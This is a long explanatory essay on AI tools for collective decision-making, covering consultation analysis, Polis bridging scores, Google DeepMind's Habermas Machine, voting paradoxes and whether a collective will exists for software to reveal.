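# What AI tools for collective decisions should reveal and what they should never replace

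## What do AI-based collective decision tools do?

A collective decision tool is software that gathers, processes or presents the views of a group making a decision. The group may be a country, a city, a housing cooperative or thirty people in a school hall. Reykjavik has run a website for this purpose since 2011, and Madrid and Barcelona opened theirs in 2016. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to analyse and produce language, have since taken over work that used to need many human readers. A British government consultation that draws 30,000 responses needs, on average, 25 analysts for three months. That figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), in which the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 50 uses of AI.

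People use most of these tools before or after they make a decision, so it helps to follow one question from beginning to end.

### A public question and its stages

Suppose a town is considering closing its main street to cars. Someone sets the question, the town gathers views, people discuss them, someone combines the results, an authority decides, and the town later reviews how the decision turned out. Real processes are messier. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes four stages, from first input to synthesis, and notes that actual platforms merge, reorder and repeat them.

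The choice of question partly determines the decision. "Should we close the street?" and "What should the street be for?" lead to different answers. AI can help frame the question by identifying people's concerns, as when a United Nations project analysed radio conversations about public policy in Uganda in 2019. It can also illustrate the options. In 2023 Helsinki used an image generator, UrbanistAI, to develop new uses for three central streets with residents and local businesses while the streets were car-free for the summer.

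When public bodies gather people's views, they use AI mostly for routine tasks. The Conference on the Future of Europe used automatic translation to accept contributions in all 24 official languages of the European Union. In 2019, Lugano, Switzerland, used speech-to-text software to collect about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles. Bogotá runs a WhatsApp chatbot that helps residents navigate the city's participation platform.

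Discussion is harder to organise. In political theory, deliberation means that people give each other reasons and may change their minds before deciding, so a thousand people posting their opinions side by side does not count. A whole town is too large to deliberate together, so organisers often convene a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. The best-known kind, the citizens' assembly, usually has 50 to 200 members. In 2021 the Chilean Senate helped bring 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and health care. An automated facilitator called Alice shared out the speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in.

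Governments have found the most obvious savings in synthesis. Cambridge city council estimated that an AI tool halved the time its staff needed to analyse residents' comments on the design of a northern neighbourhood. According to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the British government puts the cost of sorting more than 50,000 responses on water reform at £240. Its tool, Consult, took around two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These checks matter because the OECD found that, in tests on a Scottish consultation, Consult identified themes well but had difficulty detecting missing ones, and a minister who reads only the list of themes cannot detect them either.

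AI mostly plays no part in the decision itself, and the council votes as it always did, but some tools help prepare for the decision. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster. Three English councils are testing a prototype that gives planning officers an initial assessment of householders' applications. A qualified officer must review and approve every assessment before any decision, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*. Some researchers would give AI a deeper role. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce work on using AI to design the voting rules themselves in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

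Review follows the decision. Once the street has been closed for a year, people can check whether the shops survived and whether the council did what it promised. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists evaluating policies and monitoring laws among the points where citizens can take part. Three Greek municipalities use AI to record, transcribe and report on their council meetings. In France, a national advisory council provided a tool for searching the records of a citizens' convention on the end of life by asking questions in plain language.

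### Why anyone accepts a result they voted against

The town needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual preferences into one result. Majority voting is one such rule, and adding up points from ranked lists is another. The choice of rule matters. If nine councillors split four, three and two among three plans, the plan with four votes wins under a rule that counts only first choices, even though five councillors picked other plans.

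Some people will lose under any decision rule. A shopkeeper who wanted to keep the cars must now live with a closed street, because the council's vote is a binding decision, which people must follow whether or not they agreed with it. Legitimacy is the quality that gives people reason to accept the decision. Losers' consent exists when those who wanted another outcome accept the decision as fair. A decision can have either without the other, since losers may accept a rigged vote if nobody detects the rigging, and may be furious about a fair one.

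Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which citizens accept unfavourable outcomes more readily if they believe the process was fair and inclusive. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions reported high trust in government, against 22% of those who felt they had none. This is a correlation, and the causation may run partly the other way, since people who trust their government are probably quicker to feel heard. In the same survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion the public had expressed in a consultation.

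The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described democratic politics as running on two tracks. The formal public sphere consists of the institutions that make binding decisions, such as parliaments and councils. The informal public sphere is open discussion among citizens, in places such as cafés, local papers, residents' associations and online groups. In Habermas's account, citizens notice problems and form opinions in the informal sphere, and formal institutions turn some of those opinions into law. A citizens' assembly doesn't fit neatly into either sphere. A public authority often convenes it and may promise to listen, but in many cases keeps the final decision.

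### Four tasks and six values

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine four tasks that people have proposed giving to language models in collective decision-making.

Summarising condenses what people have said, as Consult did with the responses on water reform. Aggregating combines many views into a single collective result. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, does this by drafting statements meant to win a group's agreement. Representing means standing in for a person, as when a model uses what is on record about a resident to predict how she would vote on a plan she has never seen. Facilitating means helping people talk to one another, as Alice did in Chile. Another facilitating tool suggests politer wording to people during political arguments. In an experiment that Enríquez and colleagues describe, such suggestions improved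 mutual understanding without changing people's views on policy.

The tasks differ in how far the software's output departs from what participants said. A reader can check a summary against the comments behind it, but may have nothing to check a predicted vote against, because the resident never voted.

Whether these tools are good for democracy depends on what democracy is for, and Lazar and Manuali judge them by six values. Equality matters because everyone who must live under a decision has the same standing, and a procedure that gives some people more weight treats the rest as lesser members. Authorisation matters because a government's power over people is legitimate only if they have granted it. Participation matters in itself, because a resident who speaks and votes is helping to govern her town even if the result would have been the same without her. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz,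 McKinney and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason for participation. Assemblies build the capacities that citizens need for democratic work, and citizens keep those capacities only through practice.

Conciliation matters because opponents still have to share a town after the vote, so they need a way to settle their differences that both sides can accept. Transformation is the change in people's views that comes from discussion, and it is valuable because people often form their first opinions without knowing what others have at stake. Collective intelligence is the hope that many people can find better answers by pooling their knowledge than a few would.

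Enríquez and colleagues propose a different list: agency, mutual respect, equality and the strengthening of active citizenship. *Aligning Trustworthy AI with Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses freedom, equality, fraternity, the rule of law and tolerance. Only equality appears on all three lists. The list from Mentxaka and colleagues describes a good society more than a good procedure, so it is less precise for judging consultation software.

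The six values can also conflict. If a program could predict without error how every resident would vote on the street proposal, the council could skip the vote and get the same answer, with every resident counted equally. There would be no loss of collective intelligence at the moment of the count, and the town would save the cost of a ballot. But nobody would have taken part, and it is hard to say who would have authorised the result. Someone who cares mainly about good outcomes will find this less troubling than someone who thinks citizens should govern themselves, and much of the disagreement about these tools starts with this difference.

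### Showing, proposing and deciding

The four tasks sort tools by what the software does with people's views, which reveals little about how much power it has. To compare their power, it is more useful to distinguish tools that show a group something, propose something to it, or decide something for it.

A tool shows when its output describes what people in the group said, how many agree, and where they split. Polis, for example, maps how participants vote on each other's statements. The people described are well placed to object if the description is inaccurate. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes small-group conversations and produces an analysis while the participants are still in the room and can challenge it.

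A tool proposes when it offers the group something to consider adopting, such as a compromise wording or a fourth plan for the street. Because a new plan is neither true nor false, a proposal should be judged less on accuracy than on whether people are free to change or reject it and whether it crowds out their own ideas.

A tool decides when its output settles something without anyone in the group having to accept it. One way to distinguish deciding from mapping opinion or making a proposal is to ask what happens if everybody ignores the output. A map of opinion is unchanged, a proposal lapses, and a decision still takes effect.

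Enríquez and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates statements of agreement. They favour discovery, because generating statements risks replacing the group's own deliberation. The distinction is less clear in practice, since their own survey of promising work includes Policy Dreamer, a system that proposes policy alternatives beyond anything participants had put forward. Such proposals seem reasonable to want when a town is stuck between two bad plans.

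A tool can have more than one role. When Alice allots the next minute of speaking time, it makes a small decision about who gets heard. A filter that deletes abusive comments decides what everyone else can read. Even a chart of opinions can depend on thousands of such decisions. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a British tool in which several language models classify each consultation response, and the response goes under a theme only if most of them agree. People review the themes, but the tool was still less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The three labels therefore apply to particular acts, and one product may need all of them. The labels can also change with use, since software meant to propose assessments starts to decide if a planning officer approves every one without reading it.

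People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* asks what AI should do in democratic participation and what it should be kept away from. In terms of the three roles, this becomes two questions. What should a tool reveal about a group to its members, given that every picture of the group leaves something out and may change what they then think? And what should a tool never replace, however well it performs? The candidates are deliberation, the representation of minorities, accountability, and the final judgement, meaning the choice that settles a question for the group and that someone answers for.

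## Is there a collective will for a tool to reveal?

If a town has a will in the way it has a population, a good enough tool could measure it, and "the town wants the street closed" would be true or false however people were asked. If the answer depends partly on how they are asked, the tool has to claim less.

In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about what a people wants apart from the procedures for finding out. Their main reasons are that the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules, and that preferences change depending on how people are asked about them.

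### Seven ballots and two winners

Suppose seven residents rank three plans for the main street. Plan a closes it to cars, plan b closes it only at weekends, and plan c leaves it as it is. The rankings follow an example from Revel and Pénigaud.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If only first choices count, plan a wins with four of the seven votes. The Borda count also uses the lower rankings. With three options, it gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Plan a gets 4 × 2 = 8 points. Plan b gets four points from the residents who put it second behind a, four from the two who put it first, and one from the remaining resident, for a total of 9. Plan c gets 4, so plan b wins.

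A supporter of full closure has grounds to feel cheated, since most residents prefer it to any other option. But three of the seven ranked it last, and nobody ranked weekend closure last. Whether a town should pick the majority's favourite or the plan that nobody ranks last is a question about fairness that can't be answered from the ballots.

In this example, plan a at least beats each rival head to head. Borda's contemporary Nicolas de Condorcet noticed that a group may have no such option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the standard case, with three people who rank the options abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. This can happen even when everyone's ranking is reasonable. The third resident, who ranks them cab, would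 rather keep the cars, could live with full closure, and thinks that changing the rules every weekend is the worst idea.

If the council votes on the plans in pairs, whoever sets the order picks the winner. If the first vote is between a and b, a wins but then loses to c, whereas if the first vote is between b and c, b wins but then loses to a.

A cleverer rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them: the rule must accept any set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent collective ranking, put x above y whenever everyone does, rank x against y only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

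The Borda count fails the condition about pairs. If the two residents who put b first had ranked a second and c last, a would have scored 10 points and beaten b, even though no resident had changed their preference between a and b. The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible.

### How the asking changes the answer

So far the residents' preferences have stayed fixed while the rules changed. In practice, someone first has to ask people what they prefer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 survey in which 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%.

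The answer options in a poll also affect its results. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who chose from a list, 58% picked the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. The order of questions can also change the result. Among people who had just rated President Bush, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

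Some of these gaps come from mistakes that a pollster might correct, such as loaded questions. But offering voters a list of issues and giving them a blank space are both reasonable ways to ask, and they produced different results from the same electorate.

Secrecy raises the same problem in voting. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a secret ballot shields people from pressure, while a public vote makes them answerable for their choice. A shop worker whose employer opposes the closure may vote one way in a secret ballot and another by a show of hands. The secret vote seems more honest here, but less clearly so when a public vote restrains someone who would otherwise ignore how the closure affects a disabled neighbour.

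Ordinary opinion polls assume that a random sample can represent the whole population, within a margin of error. They collect people's existing opinions on questions and options that the pollster chose. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls because many of those opinions are uninformed. Organisers poll a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them discuss the issue in small groups, and poll them again. Fishkin describes the result as the public's considered judgement, or what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the question.

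A deliberative poll describes what a town would think if it were better informed. The people who didn't take part haven't changed their minds, and they will still live under the decision. The organisers also set the options, so the poll improves participants' thinking without widening their choices. A council could have good reasons to want either a deliberative poll or an ordinary one, which describes what the town thinks now.

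Discussion may also change whether a stable majority exists. In the seven-ballot example, all the residents placed the plans on a scale from no cars to the usual traffic, and liked a plan less the further it was from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when everyone's ranking fits a single scale like this. Experiments with deliberative polls are consistent with the idea that discussion brings people closer to such a shared scale, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the question needs more evidence. If the idea is right, deliberation partly creates the collective preference that the second poll records. Even with a shared scale, the choice of rule can still affect the outcome, since the two rules gave different results for the seven residents.

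### A compass for the group

Revel and Pénigaud still see a use for pictures of public opinion. A people cannot govern itself without some idea of what its members think, so it needs what Revel and Pénigaud call reasonable representations. Such a picture is an interpretation and can be wrong, but it is not arbitrary, because it changes when people's preferences change. They compare it to a compass, which helps a group find its way, rather than a geodetic marker, the fixed point from which surveyors measure.

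They draw on three French thinkers who worried about this long before language models. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon called representations of the collective will necessary fictions. Claude Lefort described democracy as a society in which the place of power is empty, meaning that the people are sovereign but who they are and what they want stays open to question. For Bernard Manin, representative government depends on a gap between those who govern and the people they govern. Direct self-rule would close that gap, and so would a representative who fully stood in for the people.

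The gap between what the people want and any picture of it is useful because it leaves room to object. Anyone who could claim that a government or a program embodied exactly what the people want could dismiss opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. An imperfect picture is safer when everyone knows it is imperfect than when people mistake it for what they actually want.

Revel and Pénigaud judge tools by two criteria. The mirror criterion is that citizens must be able to recognise themselves, both as a group and as individuals, in the picture a tool produces. The reflective criterion is that people should have considered their own wishes alongside the conflicting values of others before the tool records those wishes. An ordinary poll can meet only the mirror criterion. They say the same of Polis, because voting on other people's statements involves little reflection. In their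 view, deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine meet both criteria.

Revel and Pénigaud's own proposal, AI Reflectors, would work in two steps. Each person privately writes an answer to an open question, and a language model responds with facts, testimonies and counterarguments that encourage them to reconsider. A model then summarises everyone's considered answers, including the remaining disagreements and the reasons for them. This might not require a will matrix, a table that records or predicts how far each person agrees with each statement. Revel and Pénigaud suspect that such a table suits arguments poorly because it reduces reasons and experiences to scores.

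They admit that without the table, nobody could trace how the summary was derived from the answers. They pass too quickly over the problem of framing. A model that chooses which counterargument to put to a resident is framing the issue, though they describe the input to AI Reflectors as free of framing because people write whatever they like. By their own account, preferences depend on the setting in which people form them, so a reflector would add one more way of asking, perhaps a very good one.

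The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different complaint, that using AI to find points of agreement tends to assume away organised factions that compete for power. Revel and Pénigaud accept that democracy has an adversarial side and see their tools as an addition to it. Still, a summary of private answers leaves out who is organised, and a residents' association with a lawyer may affect the street's future more than the average opinion does.

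### How far does the indeterminacy go?

With only two options, majority rule has a strong claim to be the right rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that no other rule gives a result for every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and always responds to a change in votes in the same direction. If the council asks residents to choose between closing the street and leaving it open, the count settles which side has more support, but residents can still argue about who reduced the question to two options.

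With more options there is often still a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found one in 99.63% of the 538 American ranked-choice elections, 98.69% of the 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. This supports the main reply to Riker, which Mackie developed in the greatest detail and which challenges the factual premise of Riker's critique (Ingham, 2013). Common voting rules also usually pick the Condorcet winner. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers sports results and city rankings, 86% of elections had a clear Condorcet winner, and every rule in the study picked it at least 88% of the time.

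But exceptions do occur. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, one candidate led on first choices, another won under the city's instant-runoff rule, and a third would have beaten each of them head to head. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick head to head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

The reassuring figures may also apply less well to consultation software. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls. Some of the others will have been ties rather than cycles, but the polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is closer to a neighbourhood consultation than a state election is.

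Survey results can be similarly robust. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But "no matter how you ask" is a slight overstatement. In a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said good, but the same people split 50% to 49% in its favour when asked about themselves.

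Epistemic democrats, who trust collective intelligence, raise a different objection, which is that some political questions have better and worse answers. Condorcet also supplied the best-known argument for their trust. If voters judge a factual question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

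The argument's conditions are demanding. If voters are more often wrong than right, a larger group does worse, and if they all follow a few opinion leaders, the extra voters add almost nothing. A tool that shows everybody the same summary before they vote could weaken their independence in this way. Still, the argument applies to some of the questions the town has to decide. For example, whether closing the street will hurt the shops has a correct answer, and residents together may know more about it than the council does.

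But a correct answer about the shops is not a collective will, because residents could agree on the forecast and still disagree about how much lost trade a quieter street is worth. An epistemic democrat may believe that this question also has a right answer. The vote would then be evidence about what the town should do, but it still wouldn't show that the town has one shared will.

A tool can still miscount, misquote people or miss a lopsided majority that any fair method would have found. But indeterminacy makes it a mistake to treat one result as the people's will and every other reasonable result as an error, and more data wouldn't change that. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around Pew's 52%, but it wouldn't settle whether Pew should offer the middle answer. This is one reason Revel and Pénigaud oppose using such results as binding decisions.

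A tool should therefore report what "this group, asked this way" answered, and avoid the phrase "the people want". Pew already publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with its survey reports. The group matters as much as the question. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, so a headline about what "people" think of AI could be badly wrong if it relied on American surveys.

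A tool could turn the same seven ballots about the main street into either "the town wants full closure" or "the town wants weekend closure", depending on which rule it applied. It would do better to report that seven residents privately ranked three plans drawn up by the council, before any discussion, and that four put full closure first, three put it last, and nobody put weekend closure last.

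## How should a tool show agreement?

When a consultation draws thousands of comments, someone has to choose which views to show the council, and many tools select the ones people agree on. Agreement can mean that most residents support a statement, that some residents on each side of the argument support it, or that nobody minds it very much. Polis looks for agreement on statements that participants wrote, while the Habermas Machine writes new statements and asks participants to rank them.

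### Polis: ranking what people wrote

Polis is open-source software from the Computational Democracy Project, an American nonprofit. Taiwan used it to consult the public on rules for Uber, and Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its climate assembly in 2022. The largest conversation in the collection that Gelauff (2026) assembled for *It Takes Three to Converse* had 33,547 participants. They were early supporters of a German left-wing movement who were working out what it should stand for.

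The organiser, whom Gelauff calls the convener, writes some opening statements. A participant sees one statement at a time, such as "Vans should be able to deliver before 10am", and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can add her own statement of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. The votes fill a will matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement.

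Polis then looks for people who vote alike. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. The software first fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes vary most, to reduce the table of votes to two dimensions, so that each participant becomes a point on a map. Finally, a clustering procedure groups nearby points.

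Finally, each statement gets a score. The formula comes from the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*:

score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

Each group has one fraction. For group 1, A₁ is the number of people who agreed with the statement and V₁ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 pull a fraction based on few votes towards one half, so a single early vote can't send a statement to the top or the bottom. Multiplying the fractions makes this a form of bridging, because a low fraction in any one group lowers the whole product.

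Suppose the town's residents fall into two groups of 100 and everyone votes on two statements. The levels of support come from an example by Revel and Pénigaud.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 80 | 10 | 90 of 200 | 81/102 × 11/102 ≈ 0.086 |
| Close it on Saturdays only | 30 | 35 | 65 of 200 | 31/102 × 36/102 ≈ 0.107 |

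Full closure has 25 more supporters, but Saturday closure ranks higher. The designers wanted this effect because it stops a large group from deciding the result by numbers alone. They expected the score to pick out statements that 70 or 80% of every group supports. But the formula ranks whatever statements it has, and here about two-thirds of each group did not support the winner. A council that heard only that Saturday closure was the "top consensus statement" would be badly misled.

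Other bridging tools, such as X's Community Notes, use other formulas. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores each option by its lowest approval rate in any group. Blair and colleagues show that the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose there are 70 drivers and 30 cyclists, and each of two plans has 60 supporters. The first plan is supported by 60% of each group, and the second by all 30 cyclists and 30 of the 70 drivers. If we leave out the small additions, Polis gives the first plan 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second 0.43 × 1 = 0.43, so the second wins. Remesh gives them 0.60 and 0.43, so the first wins. Polis in effect rewards equal numbers of supporters from each group, while Remesh rewards equal rates. Both are reasonable ways to define bridging a divide, just as the Borda count and first-choice voting are both reasonable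 ways to pick a plan.

The score also depends on the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project warns. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five. According to Gelauff, Polis can report only two to five groups, so it will show at least two camps even in a town without distinct camps. No one can recompute the exported groups from the votes alone, partly because the software starts each round of calculation from the previous result.

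Blair and colleagues propose splitting the participants once for each statement, into those who approved it and those who didn't, instead of relying on a single grouping. To compute a statement's bridging score, their method checks how well it does on both sides of each split and averages the results. One version amounts to counting pairs of the statement's supporters, with more weight for pairs who disagree about more of the other statements. In tests on real votes, rankings based on these scores held up much better than Polis's when some of the votes were missing.

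### The Habermas Machine: writing a statement for the group

Google DeepMind's system starts from paragraphs instead of votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. These predictions form a will matrix before anyone has voted. The system then runs a simulated election using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner if one exists and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting their support.

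People then rank the drafts that did best in the simulation, and the same rule picks a winner from their actual rankings. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The models use the critiques and the original opinions to produce revised drafts, which the group also ranks. Finally, members choose between the first winner and the winning revised draft. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

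To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the human mediators had no critiques to work from. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the opinions.

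The critiques improved the result. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it merely because it came later and they had put more effort into it, so another 245 people ranked revisions based on their critiques against revisions made without them. The revisions based on critiques still ranked higher. These revisions also gave the minority slightly more weight than its share of the group.

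Opinions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their agreement did not rise. This comparison is the best evidence that mediation, rather than exposure to other views, increased agreement. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds that the human mediator won, so the increase may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

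The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose as before. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, so the shifts don't show what participants would think after hearing the evidence.

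### Is discovered agreement different from generated agreement?

Enríquez and colleagues favour discovering agreement over generating it, partly because discovery can correct people's mistakes about one another. Political opponents tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is. When a shopkeeper learns that most cyclists also want early deliveries, she finds out what her neighbours already think, without anyone having to persuade her. She can't learn this from a newly drafted compromise until people have voted on it.

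The distinction is hard to draw, though. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite the Habermas Machine as an example of AI that identifies areas of agreement, even though a model writes every group statement the system presents.

The agreement a tool discovers is also partly constructed. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and traced their results to three parties. The developers limited the number of groups and decided which statements got priority. The conveners wrote the opening statements, set the policy for admitting new ones and controlled who was invited. Participants worked within these limits, with access to less than half of the statements. If a convener rejects every comment about disabled parking, the tool cannot show any agreement about it. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the people behind Polis, argues that in claiming to save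 democracy they also produce a particular idea of what democracy is.

How a tool chooses what to include in a summary can affect whether people feel represented by it. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries from different algorithms. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a social choice theory method than by the Polis summary.

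Some of the votes a tool counts may be predictions. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh predicts how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. The support shown for a statement written by a person can therefore be partly predicted. With the Habermas Machine, by contrast, real people ranked the final statement, which AI wrote.

It helps to ask separately who wrote the words of an agreement and who endorsed them. Endorsement seems more important than authorship. Two neighbours who sign an agreement that a lawyer drafted have still agreed, provided they read it and could have refused.

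Authorship matters mainly because it affects what people can choose from. Someone who ranks four drafts cannot add a fifth, although her critique may influence the next set. A Polis participant can add a statement she thinks is missing, if the convener approves it. The distinction that Enríquez and colleagues draw therefore still holds, but as a matter of degree, since generating statements shifts more control over the options from the group to the software. An organiser could reduce this shift by including some of the participants' own sentences in the ranking, so that the group could choose its own words over the drafts.

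### Can a statement win by being vague?

The statement "The main street should work for everyone" would probably win wide agreement in almost any consultation. A cyclist and a delivery driver can both agree with it and still want opposite things. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay broadly sympathetic to the Habermas Machine, concedes that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements".

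Some vagueness is useful because it leaves room for unforeseen circumstances and lets people who share a goal put off arguing about the details. It can also be dangerous. In 1995 Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty on a question whose wording left doubt about what a Yes would authorise. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

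The Quebec case comes from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether vague statements attract wider agreement. It measured vagueness by how much a varied set of raters disagreed about whether a statement permits a concrete case. If p is the share of raters who answer yes, the disagreement is 4p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the raters agree, 1 when they split evenly, and 0.36 when they split 90 to 10. A statement's ambiguity score is its average disagreement over many cases. "The main street should work for everyone" would score high because raters would disagree about cases such as a van at noon.

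Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across groups in four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They also found that as the Habermas Machine's statements became more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed, so vague wording seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

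This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but the raters were language models. When Dong and colleagues compared them with human raters on 20 policies about campus speech, the two rankings of ambiguity correlated only moderately (0.48). The analysis also can't separate vagueness from other features of the statements, such as length. Bakker, one of the researchers on this study, also helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine.

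The study covers statements from ordinary conversations and small groups. It doesn't show what would happen if a system searched thousands of drafts for one that a whole town would accept. A draft that everyone slightly agrees with might beat a clear proposal that many people love and some reject. The winning draft could well be vague, since Dong and colleagues found that vague statements attract lukewarm agreement. The risk is greater when a tool records only agree or disagree, because slight agreement then counts as much as enthusiasm.

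### Easy questions, private answers and real conflicts

Lazar and Manuali worry that low-stakes settings make these methods look better than they are. The Habermas Machine experiments give some grounds for this worry. Tessler and colleagues vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and no participant stood to lose anything material, such as a parking space or a livelihood, because of the answer. People with something at stake may bargain, exaggerate or refuse to sign anything.

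Combining rankings does guard against exaggeration, because a participant can push a draft no lower than last place, however angrily she writes about it. She could still misstate her ranking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of bridging with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including a method that ranked statements by the lowest level of agreement in any group. The conflict makes this a harder test than a British online study, but it is easier than a test with the two publics would be, because peacebuilders have already chosen dialogue. The Brexit result also suggests caution about questions on which people took sides years ago.

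*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) instead criticizes the design of the Habermas Machine. Participants write or evaluate statements at only a few points, always alone, and never have to defend their reasons to another person or respond to someone else's. The procedure also ends with a group statement whether or not the group has much in common. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas, who asks people to argue in a way that is open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it, and who has called consensus "unattainable".

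Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, points out in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He argues that much of deliberation's democratic value comes from the friction of meeting an opponent.

Defenders can say that private input, like a secret ballot, protects people from pressure. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they often reported learning about other people's views. Tessler and colleagues add that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. Revel and Pénigaud note that people could instead prompt the machine to highlight disagreement.

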